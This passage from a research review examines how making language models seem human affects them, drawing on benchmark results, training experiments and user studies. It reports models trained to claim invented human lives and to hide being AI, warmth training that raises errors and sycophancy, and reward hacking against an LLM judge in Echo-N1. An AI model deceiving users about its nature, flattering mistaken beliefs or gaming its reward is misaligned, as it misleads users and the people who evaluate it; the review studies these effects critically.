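| Qwen3.5-9B, no thinking | Open | 0% | 1.10% | 86.3 (12) |

Models that write natural messages don't always hold a convincing conversation. GPT-5.5 ranked ninth for its messages but first for whole conversations. Qwen3.5-397B without thinking ranked second for its messages and seventh for whole conversations.

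Spearman's rank correlation shows how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* is the number of systems, it is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Message score has a correlation of about 0.56 with strict acceptance (the squared differences add up to 126) and about 0.38 with whole-conversation acceptance (they add up to 178). Overlap between the measures raises the first correlation, because a conversation can't achieve strict acceptance unless all its messages pass. Whole-conversation acceptance uses separate checks, so it doesn't have this overlap with message score.

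With 12 systems, a correlation must reach about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither figure shows that the rankings are related. The systems also aren't independent, since eight of the 12 are Qwen models and four models appear twice. But the figures do show that someone choosing a model by the quality of its individual messages could easily choose the wrong one.

Consistency explains much of the difference. GPT-5.5 passed every consistency check in 96% of conversations, compared with 66% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 49% for Qwen3.5-397B without thinking. A judge who sees six messages at a time can't notice that the model asked the same question 20 messages earlier.

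Thinking raised Qwen3.6-27B's whole-conversation acceptance from 32% to 74%, mainly because the model kept its facts straight more often. It also made the model's messages less concise and lowered their average score from 96.1 to 94.6, but strict acceptance still more than doubled. Qwen3.6-35B's strict acceptance fell from 6.59% to 3.03% with thinking, though this difference could be due to chance.

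An average score can also be high even when nearly every conversation contains a mistake. In emotional support scenarios, GPT-5.5 averaged 94.8 out of 100, but none of its conversations achieved strict acceptance. There were probably only ten such conversations, so zero is a weak estimate of its success rate.

The choice of judge may also have skewed the scores. As judge, Qwen3.5-397B gave itself the two highest message scores. It may write the most natural Chinese messages, but it may also favour text that resembles its own. Song and colleagues acknowledge that model family can bias automatic judges and say the scores shouldn't be treated as definitive human preferences.

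### How many conversations were valid

Strict acceptance is calculated only over valid conversations, so a model that often failed the gate could still have a high rate. Nine of the 100 conversations from Qwen3.6-35B without thinking probably failed the gate, since its strict acceptance rate of 6.59% fits 6 out of 91 and its whole-conversation rate of 36.26% fits 33 out of 91.

The same reasoning gives 91 valid conversations for Qwen3.5-9B without thinking, 96 for Qwen3.6-27B without thinking, and 99 each for Qwen3.5-397B without thinking and Qwen3.6-35B with thinking. The other seven systems have whole-number percentages, which suggests that each had 100 valid conversations.

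Counting the invalid conversations as failures barely changes strict acceptance. The rate for Qwen3.6-35B without thinking falls from 6.59% to 6%, and the order of the 12 systems stays the same. The average final score changes more. Counting that model's nine invalid conversations as zero lowers its average from the published 90.0 to about 82, below the 86.3 scored by the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B with thinking.

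### What AnthroDial's requirements leave out

AnthroDial's requirements test whether a model acts like a person. They don't measure whether it solved a user's problem, so strict acceptance isn't a task success rate in the ordinary sense. Some requirements would count against a good assistant. A model loses points for showing too much expertise or sounding like customer service, and it gets zero for admitting that it is an AI.

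If a character in one of these chats asked a friend about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a friendly but dangerous reply would pass the benchmark's tone checks, which a stiff but correct one would fail. The rule against dangerous advice should disqualify the friendly reply, but only if the software detects the danger. Song and colleagues describe automatic scans for AI disclosures, impossible claims and exact repetition. They leave safety problems that trigger no scan to the ten dimensions, but no check in those dimensions tests whether medical advice is correct.

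Some of the requirements, such as remembering what the other person said, keeping facts consistent and producing the right format, are also useful in almost any job. They may be why large models did better than small ones on whole conversations, but the benchmark can't show whether the same models would do better at tasks such as booking a flight.

### Proprietary and open-weight models

AnthroDial doesn't show a clear divide between proprietary and open-weight models. The two best systems were proprietary, but Claude Opus 4.8, also proprietary, scored 10%, behind four open-weight systems, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 22% and Qwen3.5-397B with thinking at 18%. The three proprietary models averaged 22%, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

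Even the order near the top is uncertain. With 100 conversations, the margin of error puts Gemini's true rate between about 24% and 42%, and DeepSeek's between 15% and 31%. Claude's range is roughly 5% to 17%, so its gap from Gemini is unlikely to be due to chance.

All three proprietary models ran without thinking, so the fairest comparison for Claude's 10% is Qwen3.5-397B's 12% without thinking, which is practically the same. The proprietary models might have done better with thinking turned on.

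Hasan and colleagues provide another comparison from the data they used to train models. Eight models each wrote between 809 and 1,047 dialogues for invented patients, and GPT-5 scored the dialogues with HL16Q, the weighted sum of 16 traits. Higher scores (closer to zero) are more human-like.

| Model | Weights | Average HL16Q score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | Open | −2.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Open | −3.59 |
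| GPT-5 | Proprietary | −3.72 |
| GPT-5-nano | Proprietary | −3.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Proprietary | −4.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Proprietary | −4.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | Proprietary | −5.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | −5.38 |

Both open-weight models scored higher than all six proprietary ones. GPT-4.1 scored lowest, well below GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family. Scores in that family fell as the models got bigger. In the GPT-5 family, GPT-5 scored highest and GPT-5-mini lowest, so scores did not consistently rise or fall with size.

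GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano differ by 1.38 points. HL16Q weights brevity so heavily that a one-point difference in the rating for brief, casual replies would be enough to explain this gap. The table therefore shows that a more capable model can score as less human-like, but it doesn't show that people would agree with the score.

Hasan and colleagues' side-by-side test supplies human judgements for two models from 2024. Before any extra training, the open-weight Qwen2.5-14B won 53.6% of its comparisons for human-likeness, while GPT-4o-mini, a proprietary model, won 34.3%. Their ratings imply that people would pick Qwen about 63% of the time if the two met directly. Yet GPT-4o-mini did better on all three tests of emotional intelligence that the researchers ran:

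| Measure | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness rating from people | 1,519 | 1,424 |
| EmoBench, understanding emotions | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| EmoBench, applying that understanding | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| EQ-Bench 3 | 54.65 | 61.35 |

Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study, is a more extreme case. It started with one of the better HL16Q scores of the seven models the researchers later trained, but it had by far the worst emotional intelligence results, including 0.01 on EmoBench's understanding test.

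Training models to be assistants may be part of the reason. *DialogBench* (Ou, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 models, now old, on 12 dialogue tasks meant to show human-like ability. Training models to follow instructions improved their human-likeness to some extent, but training them to act as AI assistants could weaken their grasp of people's emotions and everyday life. This would affect any model trained as an assistant, whether or not its weights are public.

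Other evaluations described earlier are also inconclusive. The two open-weight voice systems did poorly, but GPT-4.5's lead over the open-weight Llama in the three-party Turing test disappeared with the basic prompt, and proprietary models came both first and last in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Whether a model is open-weight is therefore a poor guide to how human it will seem, which depends more on the particular model, its prompt and its settings.

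The evidence that proprietary models do better is somewhat stronger for competence than for human-likeness. Pei and colleagues' annotators accepted proprietary models' responses more often overall, though not for every model.

### Scoring the same replies for both

All these comparisons use averages for whole models, which can't show whether the replies that seemed human were also the ones that worked. Suppose 70% of a model's replies seem human and 70% succeed at the task. The share that do both could be as high as 70%, if they are the same replies, or as low as 40%. In general, if *h* is the share that seem human and *t* is the share that succeed, the share that do both lies in this range:

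$$\max(0,\; h + t - 1) \;\le\; \text{both} \;\le\; \min(h,\; t)$$

To find out where in the range a model falls, researchers need to score each reply or conversation for both human-likeness and task success. Very few studies seem to do this, so the relationship between the two is still largely unmeasured. None of the evaluations in this section reports how often the same assistant reply both seemed human to people and completed a user's task.

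For *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, two annotators rated the simulated user's messages in 300 conversations for human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the user's goal. Paired ratings like these could show how human-likeness relates to task quality if they covered the assistant, but they cover a model playing a customer. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* deliberately separated human-likeness from task success by telling annotators to ignore whether the agent completed the task.

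*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) shows that a model can complete tasks as often as people do without behaving like them. Its simulated shoppers matched real ones on task completion and on the number of turns they took, but they chose different products and used different strategies.

*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) measures human-likeness and listener preference, but not task success. On average, listeners judged the synthetic voice more human-like than a human actor's 19% of the time and preferred it for conversation 36% of the time.

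The closest recent evidence about task success concerns user satisfaction rather than human-likeness. In *GAUGE* (2026), three annotators rated how satisfied the user would be in 150 conversations with agents that had tasks to complete. The annotators agreed well with each other, but their ratings did not predict whether the agent had completed its task. The agent failed in 57.5% of the conversations rated satisfactory, compared with 57.3% of all conversations.

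People might notice a failed task more easily when rating satisfaction than when rating how human the agent sounds. If so, human-likeness ratings would be an even worse guide to success than satisfaction ratings. *GAUGE* also tested an LLM judge that knew the agent's rules and checked whether the task had been resolved. On a more typical mix of tasks, 40.2% of all conversations failed, compared with 20.0% of those the judge accepted.

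## What training a model to seem human does to its other abilities

Comparing finished models can't show whether seeming human weakens a model's abilities, because the models differ in many other ways. Training experiments give better evidence because researchers can test the same model before and after making it sound more human. The clearest loss so far is in following exact instructions. Scores for knowledge and reasoning mostly haven't fallen where researchers checked them, but several teams didn't check. The size of any loss depends heavily on the replies the model is trained on.

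### The usual recipe

The simplest method is to pair a human-sounding reply with a formal one and train the model towards the first. In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkuş had Llama 3 405B write questions and Llama 3 70B answer each one twice. It was prompted once to chat like a friend, with contractions, jokes and personal stories, and once to be formal, precise and impersonal. This produced 10,884 pairs on 256 topics. They then used DPO to train three open-weight models towards the friendly answers. Training took less than four hours per model on two GPUs.

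For a prompt *x*, a preferred reply *y*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected reply *y*<sup>−</sup>, DPO adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

π is the probability the model now gives a reply, and π<sub>0</sub> is the probability before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can drift from its original behaviour. Çalık and Akkuş set β to 0.1. At the start of training, both fractions equal 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the friendly reply ten times more likely and the formal one ten times less likely, the bracket rises to 4.6 and the loss falls to 0.49.

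This formula does not depend on which reply is true. The model learns whatever consistently separates the preferred replies from the rejected ones, whether or not the developer intended it. If the friendly replies also tend to be less precise or less honest, the model will learn to be less precise or less honest too.

### Instruction-following fell most

In 2,000 votes, people picked the retrained Qwen2.5-7B as more human than the official version 89.5% of the time. The rate was almost the same for Llama 3 8B and was 79.6% for Mistral Nemo. But the test questions came from the same process as the training questions, so the models had been trained on very similar chats. The official models also tended to identify themselves as language models, and some of the improvement may come from removing that disclosure.

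Çalık and Akkuş also ran six standard benchmarks. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | −9.11 | −3.01 | −9.29 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | −0.23 | −0.41 | +3.02 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard maths) | −0.23 | 0.00 | +1.73 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | −0.45 | +1.01 | −0.34 |
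| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | +0.40 | −0.03 | +0.91 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | +0.41 | +1.24 | +0.03 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Llama's score fell from 74 to 65. Çalık and Akkuş still conclude that there was no noticeable loss in accuracy, because the average over all six benchmarks fell by only 1.20, 0.20 and 0.65 points, although Llama's individual scores imply a fall of about 1.5. The average hides Llama's drop on IFEval, which would matter a lot to anyone who needs replies in a fixed format.

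Scores on the other five benchmarks barely changed, but some were already too low to fall much. Qwen scored zero on the maths test both before and after training, and Llama started below 2 out of 100 on GPQA and MuSR. MMLU-Pro is better evidence because the models started between 28 and 37, so their scores had room to fall. All three rose slightly.

Çalık and Akkuş don't explain why instruction-following declined most. It probably did so because the rejected replies came from a prompt asking for structure and precision, so training made those qualities less likely. Çalık and Akkuş had expected some loss and tried to limit it with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Heavier training might have caused a larger loss.

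### Learning an invented life

In one of the training pairs, the preferred reply passes on advice from the speaker's grandma, while the rejected reply explains that a language model has no personal experiences or emotions. Training on this pair makes a false statement more likely and a true one less likely. In another pair, the preferred reply tells someone struggling to meditate, "I've been there too".

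The friendly replies contain these inventions because the prompt used to generate them told Llama "You are a human" and that it didn't need to mention being an AI. In a sample conversation, the retrained Llama also claimed to love writing about personal experiences, such as travel stories.

An invented biography is usually a mistake, but here it was labeled as the right answer in the training data. Such training encourages replies like the friendly but dangerous one about warfarin. None of the six benchmarks would detect the problem, since none includes questions about a model's life.

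Developers could avoid much of this by choosing their pairs more carefully. In the same dataset, a preferred reply to a question about daily routine cheerfully admits that the speaker is "just a chatbot". That reply sounds casual without claiming a human life, so a developer could keep pairs like it and remove the pair that mentions a grandmother.

Some researchers deliberately train models to claim feelings. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The judge, an LLM, gave higher scores to replies that expressed feelings more strongly, partly to keep the models from becoming distant. The paper does not claim that the feelings are real, but users of such a model may never see that caveat.

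### Training on a human-likeness score

Hasan and colleagues used their HL16Q score to pick the preferred reply in each pair, and kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed. Scores rose with training in all seven models, with no clear link between a model's size and its improvement. Brevity changed more than any other trait in Qwen2.5-14B.

People noticed this change much less than the one Çalık and Akkuş made. Qwen2.5-14B's win rate rose to 61.8%, but its ratings before and after training imply that people would pick the retrained version over the original only about 55% of the time. The original was already playing a patient under a persona prompt, so there were presumably fewer assistant habits for training to remove.

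Several traits, including brevity and follow-up questions, also varied less after training. This could be a problem for practice patients because, although each might seem more human on its own, a student who met twenty would find them unusually alike.

Hasan and colleagues repeated the emotional intelligence tests after training to check for side effects. The first number in each cell is from before training.

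| Model | EmoBench, understanding | EmoBench, applying | EQ-Bench 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 22.70 → 27.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.15 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.27 | 33.65 → 46.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.51 → 0.55 | 40.75 → 49.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.38 → 0.40 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 54.65 → 52.25 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.50 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 58.70 → 58.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.74 | 58.75 → 56.65 |
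| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 63.20 → 62.65 |

The three smallest models gained between 4 and 13 points on EQ-Bench 3, while the four largest lost up to 2.4, so emotional intelligence mostly held up. Hasan and colleagues make the broader claim in their abstract that the training did not affect "overall performance", but they didn't test facts, reasoning or task completion. They acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't cover every ability. For a model playing a practice patient, a useful test would be whether it still describes its symptoms correctly.

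Training on a score can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score should measure. *Echo-N1* (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 when a judge rated its reply as more likely to be human than machine, and 0 otherwise. Using a leading language model as the judge led to severe reward hacking. The researchers had already found that such models were bad at recognising a human tone. HL16Q also relies on an LLM judge, but developers can at least check which of the 16 ratings raised the total.

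### Better messages, but lost facts

Song and colleagues trained two Qwen models for the private chats in their AnthroDial benchmark. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to copy 16,436 examples from generated conversations that had passed the benchmark's checks, some after repairs. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the benchmark's ten dimensions. Only the larger model ran with thinking.

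| Model and stage | Strict acceptance | Whole-conversation acceptance | Average message score | Passed every consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 16% | 74% | 94.6 | 77% |
| After fine-tuning | 19% | 84% | 94.7 | 87% |
| After reinforcement learning | 39% | 83% | 98.3 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0% | 1% | 86.3 | 3% |
| After fine-tuning | 13% | 32% | 96.6 | 45% |
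| After reinforcement learning | 18% | 40% | 98.3 | 49% |

Training raised the 27B model's strict acceptance from 16% to 39%. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the best model that Song and colleagues hadn't trained, reached 32%. The 9B model matched the 27B model on average message score and had the best scores of all 16 systems for naturalness, concision and rhythm. But its strict acceptance was only 18%, largely because it lost track of earlier facts. It passed every consistency check in about half of its conversations.

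The reward may explain part of this. It combined a score for messages with a score for the whole conversation:

$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{messages}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{conversation}}$$

Messages counted for 70% of the reward but only 50% of the benchmark's final score. During reinforcement learning, the 9B model's message score rose from 96.6 to 98.3, while its average score for whole conversations fell from 87.1 to 86.5.

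Song and colleagues tried to direct training towards weak skills. In the 30% of the reward that scored whole conversations, they multiplied each dimension's weight by 1.2 minus the model's estimated ability, and also adjusted it for how well the current conversation matched that ability. The 9B model began this stage with an ability of about 0.70 for consistency and 0.97 for emotional fit, which gives multipliers of 0.50 and 0.23. But the extra weight for consistency came only from the other whole-conversation dimensions, so scores for individual messages still made up 70% of the reward. Model size and the lack of thinking probably mattered too.

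Training also reduced the 27B model's initiative, even though it improved other human-like qualities. The model passed all the initiative checks in 98% of conversations before training and 88% afterwards.

The results probably overstate how well the training would work elsewhere, because reinforcement learning used the same characters, scenarios and judges as the benchmark. Song and colleagues also report no scores for general knowledge or task completion. Wang and colleagues' result may be overstated for a similar reason. Their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on their psychological scenarios, beat Qwen3-32B at showing several psychological patterns at once, but the test came from the same project as the training data.

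### Preferred replies can be less like people's own

These methods train models towards replies that a judge marks as human, which may differ from what people would write. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) calls this difference the Turing-test gap. In its experiments, models trained with DPO on pairs of human-written replies became better at matching people's preferences, but in most settings they gave a lower probability to human-written replies they hadn't seen.

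An invented example shows why. Suppose 30% of people answer a question with a joke and 70% answer it plainly, and a model starts with the same mix. If readers prefer jokes, and training triples the weight on them, the new share is:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 3}{0.3 \times 3 + 0.7} \approx 56\%$$

If readers prefer plain answers, and training cuts the weight on jokes to a third of its original value, the share of jokes falls to 12.5%. Either preference moves the model away from the human share of 30%, even though people wrote every example.

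*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) describes a persistent boundary between meaning and style in models' imitations of people. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) suggests that training can improve style without harming meaning. Rewarding a model for matching the content of a real user's message did not make its messages significantly more human-like. Rewarding it for being hard to distinguish from the real user did, and the content of its messages still matched the user's. This match does not show that the content was correct, however, because the user may have been wrong.

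### Warmth training and factual errors

The strongest evidence of factual errors comes from experiments on warmth, which is related to human-likeness but distinct from it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as how far a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. The study tracked warmth with a measure from Cheng and colleagues, who found a correlation of only 0.45 between warmth and human-like tone in models' replies.

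Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The warm models' error rates rose on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and errors often rose more when the user added something personal or a mistaken belief.

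| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions, since the averages are lower. The Oxford Internet Institute's web summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of a question about whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models would call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

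The problem mostly didn't show up on standard benchmarks. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a maths test, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. This makes the stable knowledge scores in Çalık and Akkuş less reassuring, because their friendlier models might also have made more mistakes in ordinary conversation, where nobody tested them.

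Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth was responsible by fine-tuning three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. This suggests that fine-tuning alone didn't cause the errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in ways other than warmth.

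Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and added a control that Ibrahim and colleagues hadn't used, in which they trained on the original replies without changing their tone. They also made a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. The table shows the average change in accuracy for three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

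| Test | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Warm replies to test-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | −7.0 | −5.7 | −0.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −7.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | −5.0 | −5.3 | 0.0 |

Accuracy fell about as much when training added no warmth as when it did. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to training on long conversations when the tests used single questions. When the training data resembled the tests, the drop almost disappeared. But that data came from the training portions of the tests' own datasets and from similar sources, so practice on such questions could have hidden a drop caused by warmth.

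Their other results also suggest that warmth can do harm. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, training for warmth on data resembling the test lowered honesty in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the tone varied with the subject, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without retraining it, lowered its trivia score from 73% to 62%, so training data can't explain that drop.

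Both studies can be right. Shi and colleagues tested only small models, which may forget more during any fine-tuning, and trained them on about ten times as many conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, and warmth remains the better explanation for those. Nobody seems to have run both controls on the same models, and neither study retrained a leading model from 2026.

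The published claim has also become more cautious. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reported the same average increase of 7.4 points. The 2026 title says only that warmth training "can" reduce accuracy, and the paper now adds that other ways of making a model warm may not have the same effect.

### Training a model to sound less human

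Cheng and colleagues developed a method called DumT that trains a model to sound less human, the reverse of the usual aim. They selected 500 pairs of replies from existing user preference datasets, choosing pairs in which the preferred reply also had the less human-like tone according to HumT. They then trained Llama 3 8B on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they trained another copy on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs.

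DumT had a less human-like tone than both the original model and the comparison copy. It also scored higher than the original on RewardBench, which tests whether a model favours the better of two answers. But the comparison copy did about as well, so the improvement probably came from preference training in general and not from the change in tone.

RewardBench is also a weak test of whether DumT preserved the model's abilities, because tone affects the score. In one set of maths problems, 94% of the wrong answers contain the word "I" and almost none of the right ones do. A model that learned to avoid "I" could pick the right answers there without being any better at maths. DumT did worse on the Chat part of the test, where the better answers tend to sound more human. Cheng and colleagues made the tone less human without an overall loss on this benchmark, but the benchmark doesn't measure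 whether the model's own answers are correct.

Pushing a model towards accuracy can also make it too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with an ordinary prompt and one that put accuracy first. The accuracy prompt made every model less likely to flatter or wrongly agree with users, but seven of the eight more often failed to validate users when it was warranted. In a smaller test with four assistants, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two. *FIGS* changed only the prompt, so training on examples that are both kind and correct might do better.

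## Whether users want human-like replies

Users tend to like a friendly manner but dislike it when a program claims to have feelings, and their opinion usually depends more on whether the program does its job. Their stated preferences also differ from the choices they make when comparing two replies. Users therefore don't show the clear preference for human-like models that might lead a developer to accept some loss of precision.

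### The most human voice and the preferred voice

*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* tests whether people would rather talk to the voice that sounds most human. The researchers took 120 replies from role-played calls in which trained actors improvised as customer-service staff. Six commercial text-to-speech systems spoke the same words, each in eight voices. Listeners heard the caller's last message and then two versions of the reply through a simulated phone line. One group chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and another chose the agent they would prefer to talk to.

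In the first experiment, both versions were synthetic, and 455 listeners made 13,649 choices. The table shows how often a typical listener would choose each of four systems over an average one.

| System | Sounds more like a real person | Prefer to talk to |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

The change for ElevenLabs could be due to chance, but the other three changes are significant. Of the remaining two systems, Cartesia came first on preference and almost tied with Rime on human-likeness, while OpenAI came last on both. Testing only human-likeness would have put Rime far ahead of Google, although listeners were equally willing to talk to either.

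In the second experiment, 199 new listeners compared a system with the actor's own recording. They judged the system more human-like 19% of the time and preferred it 36% of the time. All six systems fell well short of the actors on human-likeness, but listeners preferred Cartesia to the actor 49% of the time. Listeners can therefore like a synthetic voice about as much as a real person's even when it sounds clearly less human.

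Some of the rise from 19% to 36% may come from differences in taste. If listeners disagree more about whom they like than about who sounds human, their combined choices will move towards 50%. But this can't explain why the systems changed places in the first experiment. The researchers also tested whether listeners had chosen less consistently on one of the questions, and the results didn't fit this explanation.

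Listeners tended to favour faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses when judging both preference and human-likeness. More varied pitch helped a voice on preference but not reliably on human-likeness. Voices from the same system varied about three-quarters as much as the systems themselves, so testing one voice per system could give the wrong ranking.

Instead of asking listeners, developers often use software to predict how natural a recording will sound. In this study, the higher a recording scored on two such programs, UTMOS and UTMOSv2, the less likely listeners were to choose it as more human. Scores from a third, NISQA, were not linked to human-likeness, and none of the three predicted which recordings listeners preferred. All three scored the actors below every synthetic system, although listeners found the actors the most human.

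Both agents in each comparison spoke the same words, which a person had originally improvised. This isolated the effect of the voice, but the experiments did not test which agent would solve the caller's problem. Listeners also heard only one reply of 8 to 30 words per comparison. They might choose differently after a ten-minute call with the preferred voice that didn't get them a refund.

### Preferred text is slightly less human-like

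When people choose between written replies, they also slightly prefer less human-like ones. Cheng and colleagues used HumT, their measure of human-like tone, to score more than 400,000 examples from five datasets of preferred and rejected replies. The preferred replies had a less human-like tone in all five.

The difference was largest in PRISM, a dataset with ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, many of them about contested subjects such as religion and politics. Even there, the preferred replies were only about 4% less human-like. On average, rejected replies were about 1.08 times as likely to follow "he said" or "she said" as "it said", and preferred replies about 1.04 times. (The paper's worked example gives these two numbers the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

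Cheng and colleagues found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. In the LMSYS dataset, the preferred replies were less human-like on every topic. Greetings were an exception in the PRISM dataset, where the preferred replies were 3% more human-like, but this difference could be due to chance.

These datasets don't isolate tone from content. In one example, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. The rejected reply begins "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one starts with a list of methods. The user may have chosen the second reply because it was more useful. The two replies also came from different models, and the better model may have been less chatty. The ratings in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from an AI model instead of users.

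A smaller study by Cheng and colleagues made a closer comparison, between Llama 3 8B and DumT, a version of it that they had trained to sound less human. They selected 500 prompts for which DumT's reply was clearly less human-like than the original's, and three people compared each pair of replies. The majority preferred DumT for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so there was little sign of a preference for either tone.

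The participants' comments are more informative than this near tie. People who chose DumT described its replies as "less wordy" and "more to the point", and some disliked the original's pretence of emotion. One wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry". People who chose the original called it "friendly" and "engaging". Developers could cut filler and false claims of emotion without making the model cold.

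### Which human-like behaviours people accept

Kim and colleagues asked about these behaviours separately. Three people marked which human-like behaviours each model reply contained, then rated how appropriate each behaviour was from a model and how appropriate it would be if a person had written the same reply. They also rated how helpful the reply was.

| Behaviour | More appropriate from | Helpfulness of replies that contain it |
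|---|---|---|
| Claiming feelings, personhood or a body | A person | Lower |
| Expressing or seeking a relationship with the user | A person | Lower |
| Empathy and agreement | A person | Higher |
| Refusing a request or changing the subject | A model | Lower |
| Admitting limitations, resisting personification or suggesting outside help | A model | Mixed |

The gap between model and person was widest for the first two rows. Raters also found empathy more fitting from a person, but still considered it appropriate from a model in every type of conversation. The results match comments in Cheng and colleagues' study, where people objected more to pretence than to friendliness.

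Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate each behaviour's link with helpfulness separately, but this doesn't show that the behaviours caused the ratings. A reply in which the model claims to have had a childhood, for example, may also be worse in other ways. The helpfulness ratings were also based on impressions, and nobody checked whether the replies had solved a problem. This matters most for agreement, because a reply that endorses a user's mistaken belief may seem helpful. Kim and colleagues recommend keeping empathy and agreement, but they advise caution because of this risk.

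A language model had simulated the users, so the raters weren't judging their own conversations either. A real user might accept behaviour that an observer finds odd. The models claimed human qualities most often in role-play and romantic conversations, where some users want them to.

A developer can try to remove only the unwelcome behaviours by changing the model's instructions. Kim and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-4.1-mini that was meant to discourage claims of feelings and relationships without affecting empathy or admissions of limitations. The claims fell, but empathy rose by 8 percentage points and admissions of limitations by about 13. A prompt refined by software over several rounds reduced the claims further and kept the other behaviours closer to their original levels.

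### Human-likeness compared with performance

Neither of these studies varied how well the model worked. *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots* (Law, Følstad and van As, 2022) varied human-likeness and performance separately. In the study, 251 people used a chatbot for an invented bank. Some got a version that had a human picture, called itself Robin and said it was happy to help, while others got one that introduced itself as an automated agent and wrote impersonally.

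Each participant asked the chatbot about loan interest rates, then about how to apply for a loan, and finally for an appointment with an adviser. On the second task, the chatbot understood the question at once, understood it after the participant rephrased it, or never understood it. Participants rated their trust in the chatbot for each task from 1 to 7. The table shows average trust for the second task.

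| What happened | Human-like chatbot | Machine-like chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Understood at once | 5.64 | 4.77 |
| Understood after rephrasing | 4.88 | 4.55 |
| Never understood | 1.40 | 1.33 |

On the first task, where nothing went wrong, people trusted the human-like chatbot more (5.73 versus 5.24). Its style had no significant effect on trust in the second or third task. Overall trust in the chatbot was about a third of a point higher with a human-like style, and about 1.6 points lower after a failure that the chatbot never repaired. The human-like style also didn't reduce the loss of trust when the chatbot failed. Trust recovered on the third task for both versions.

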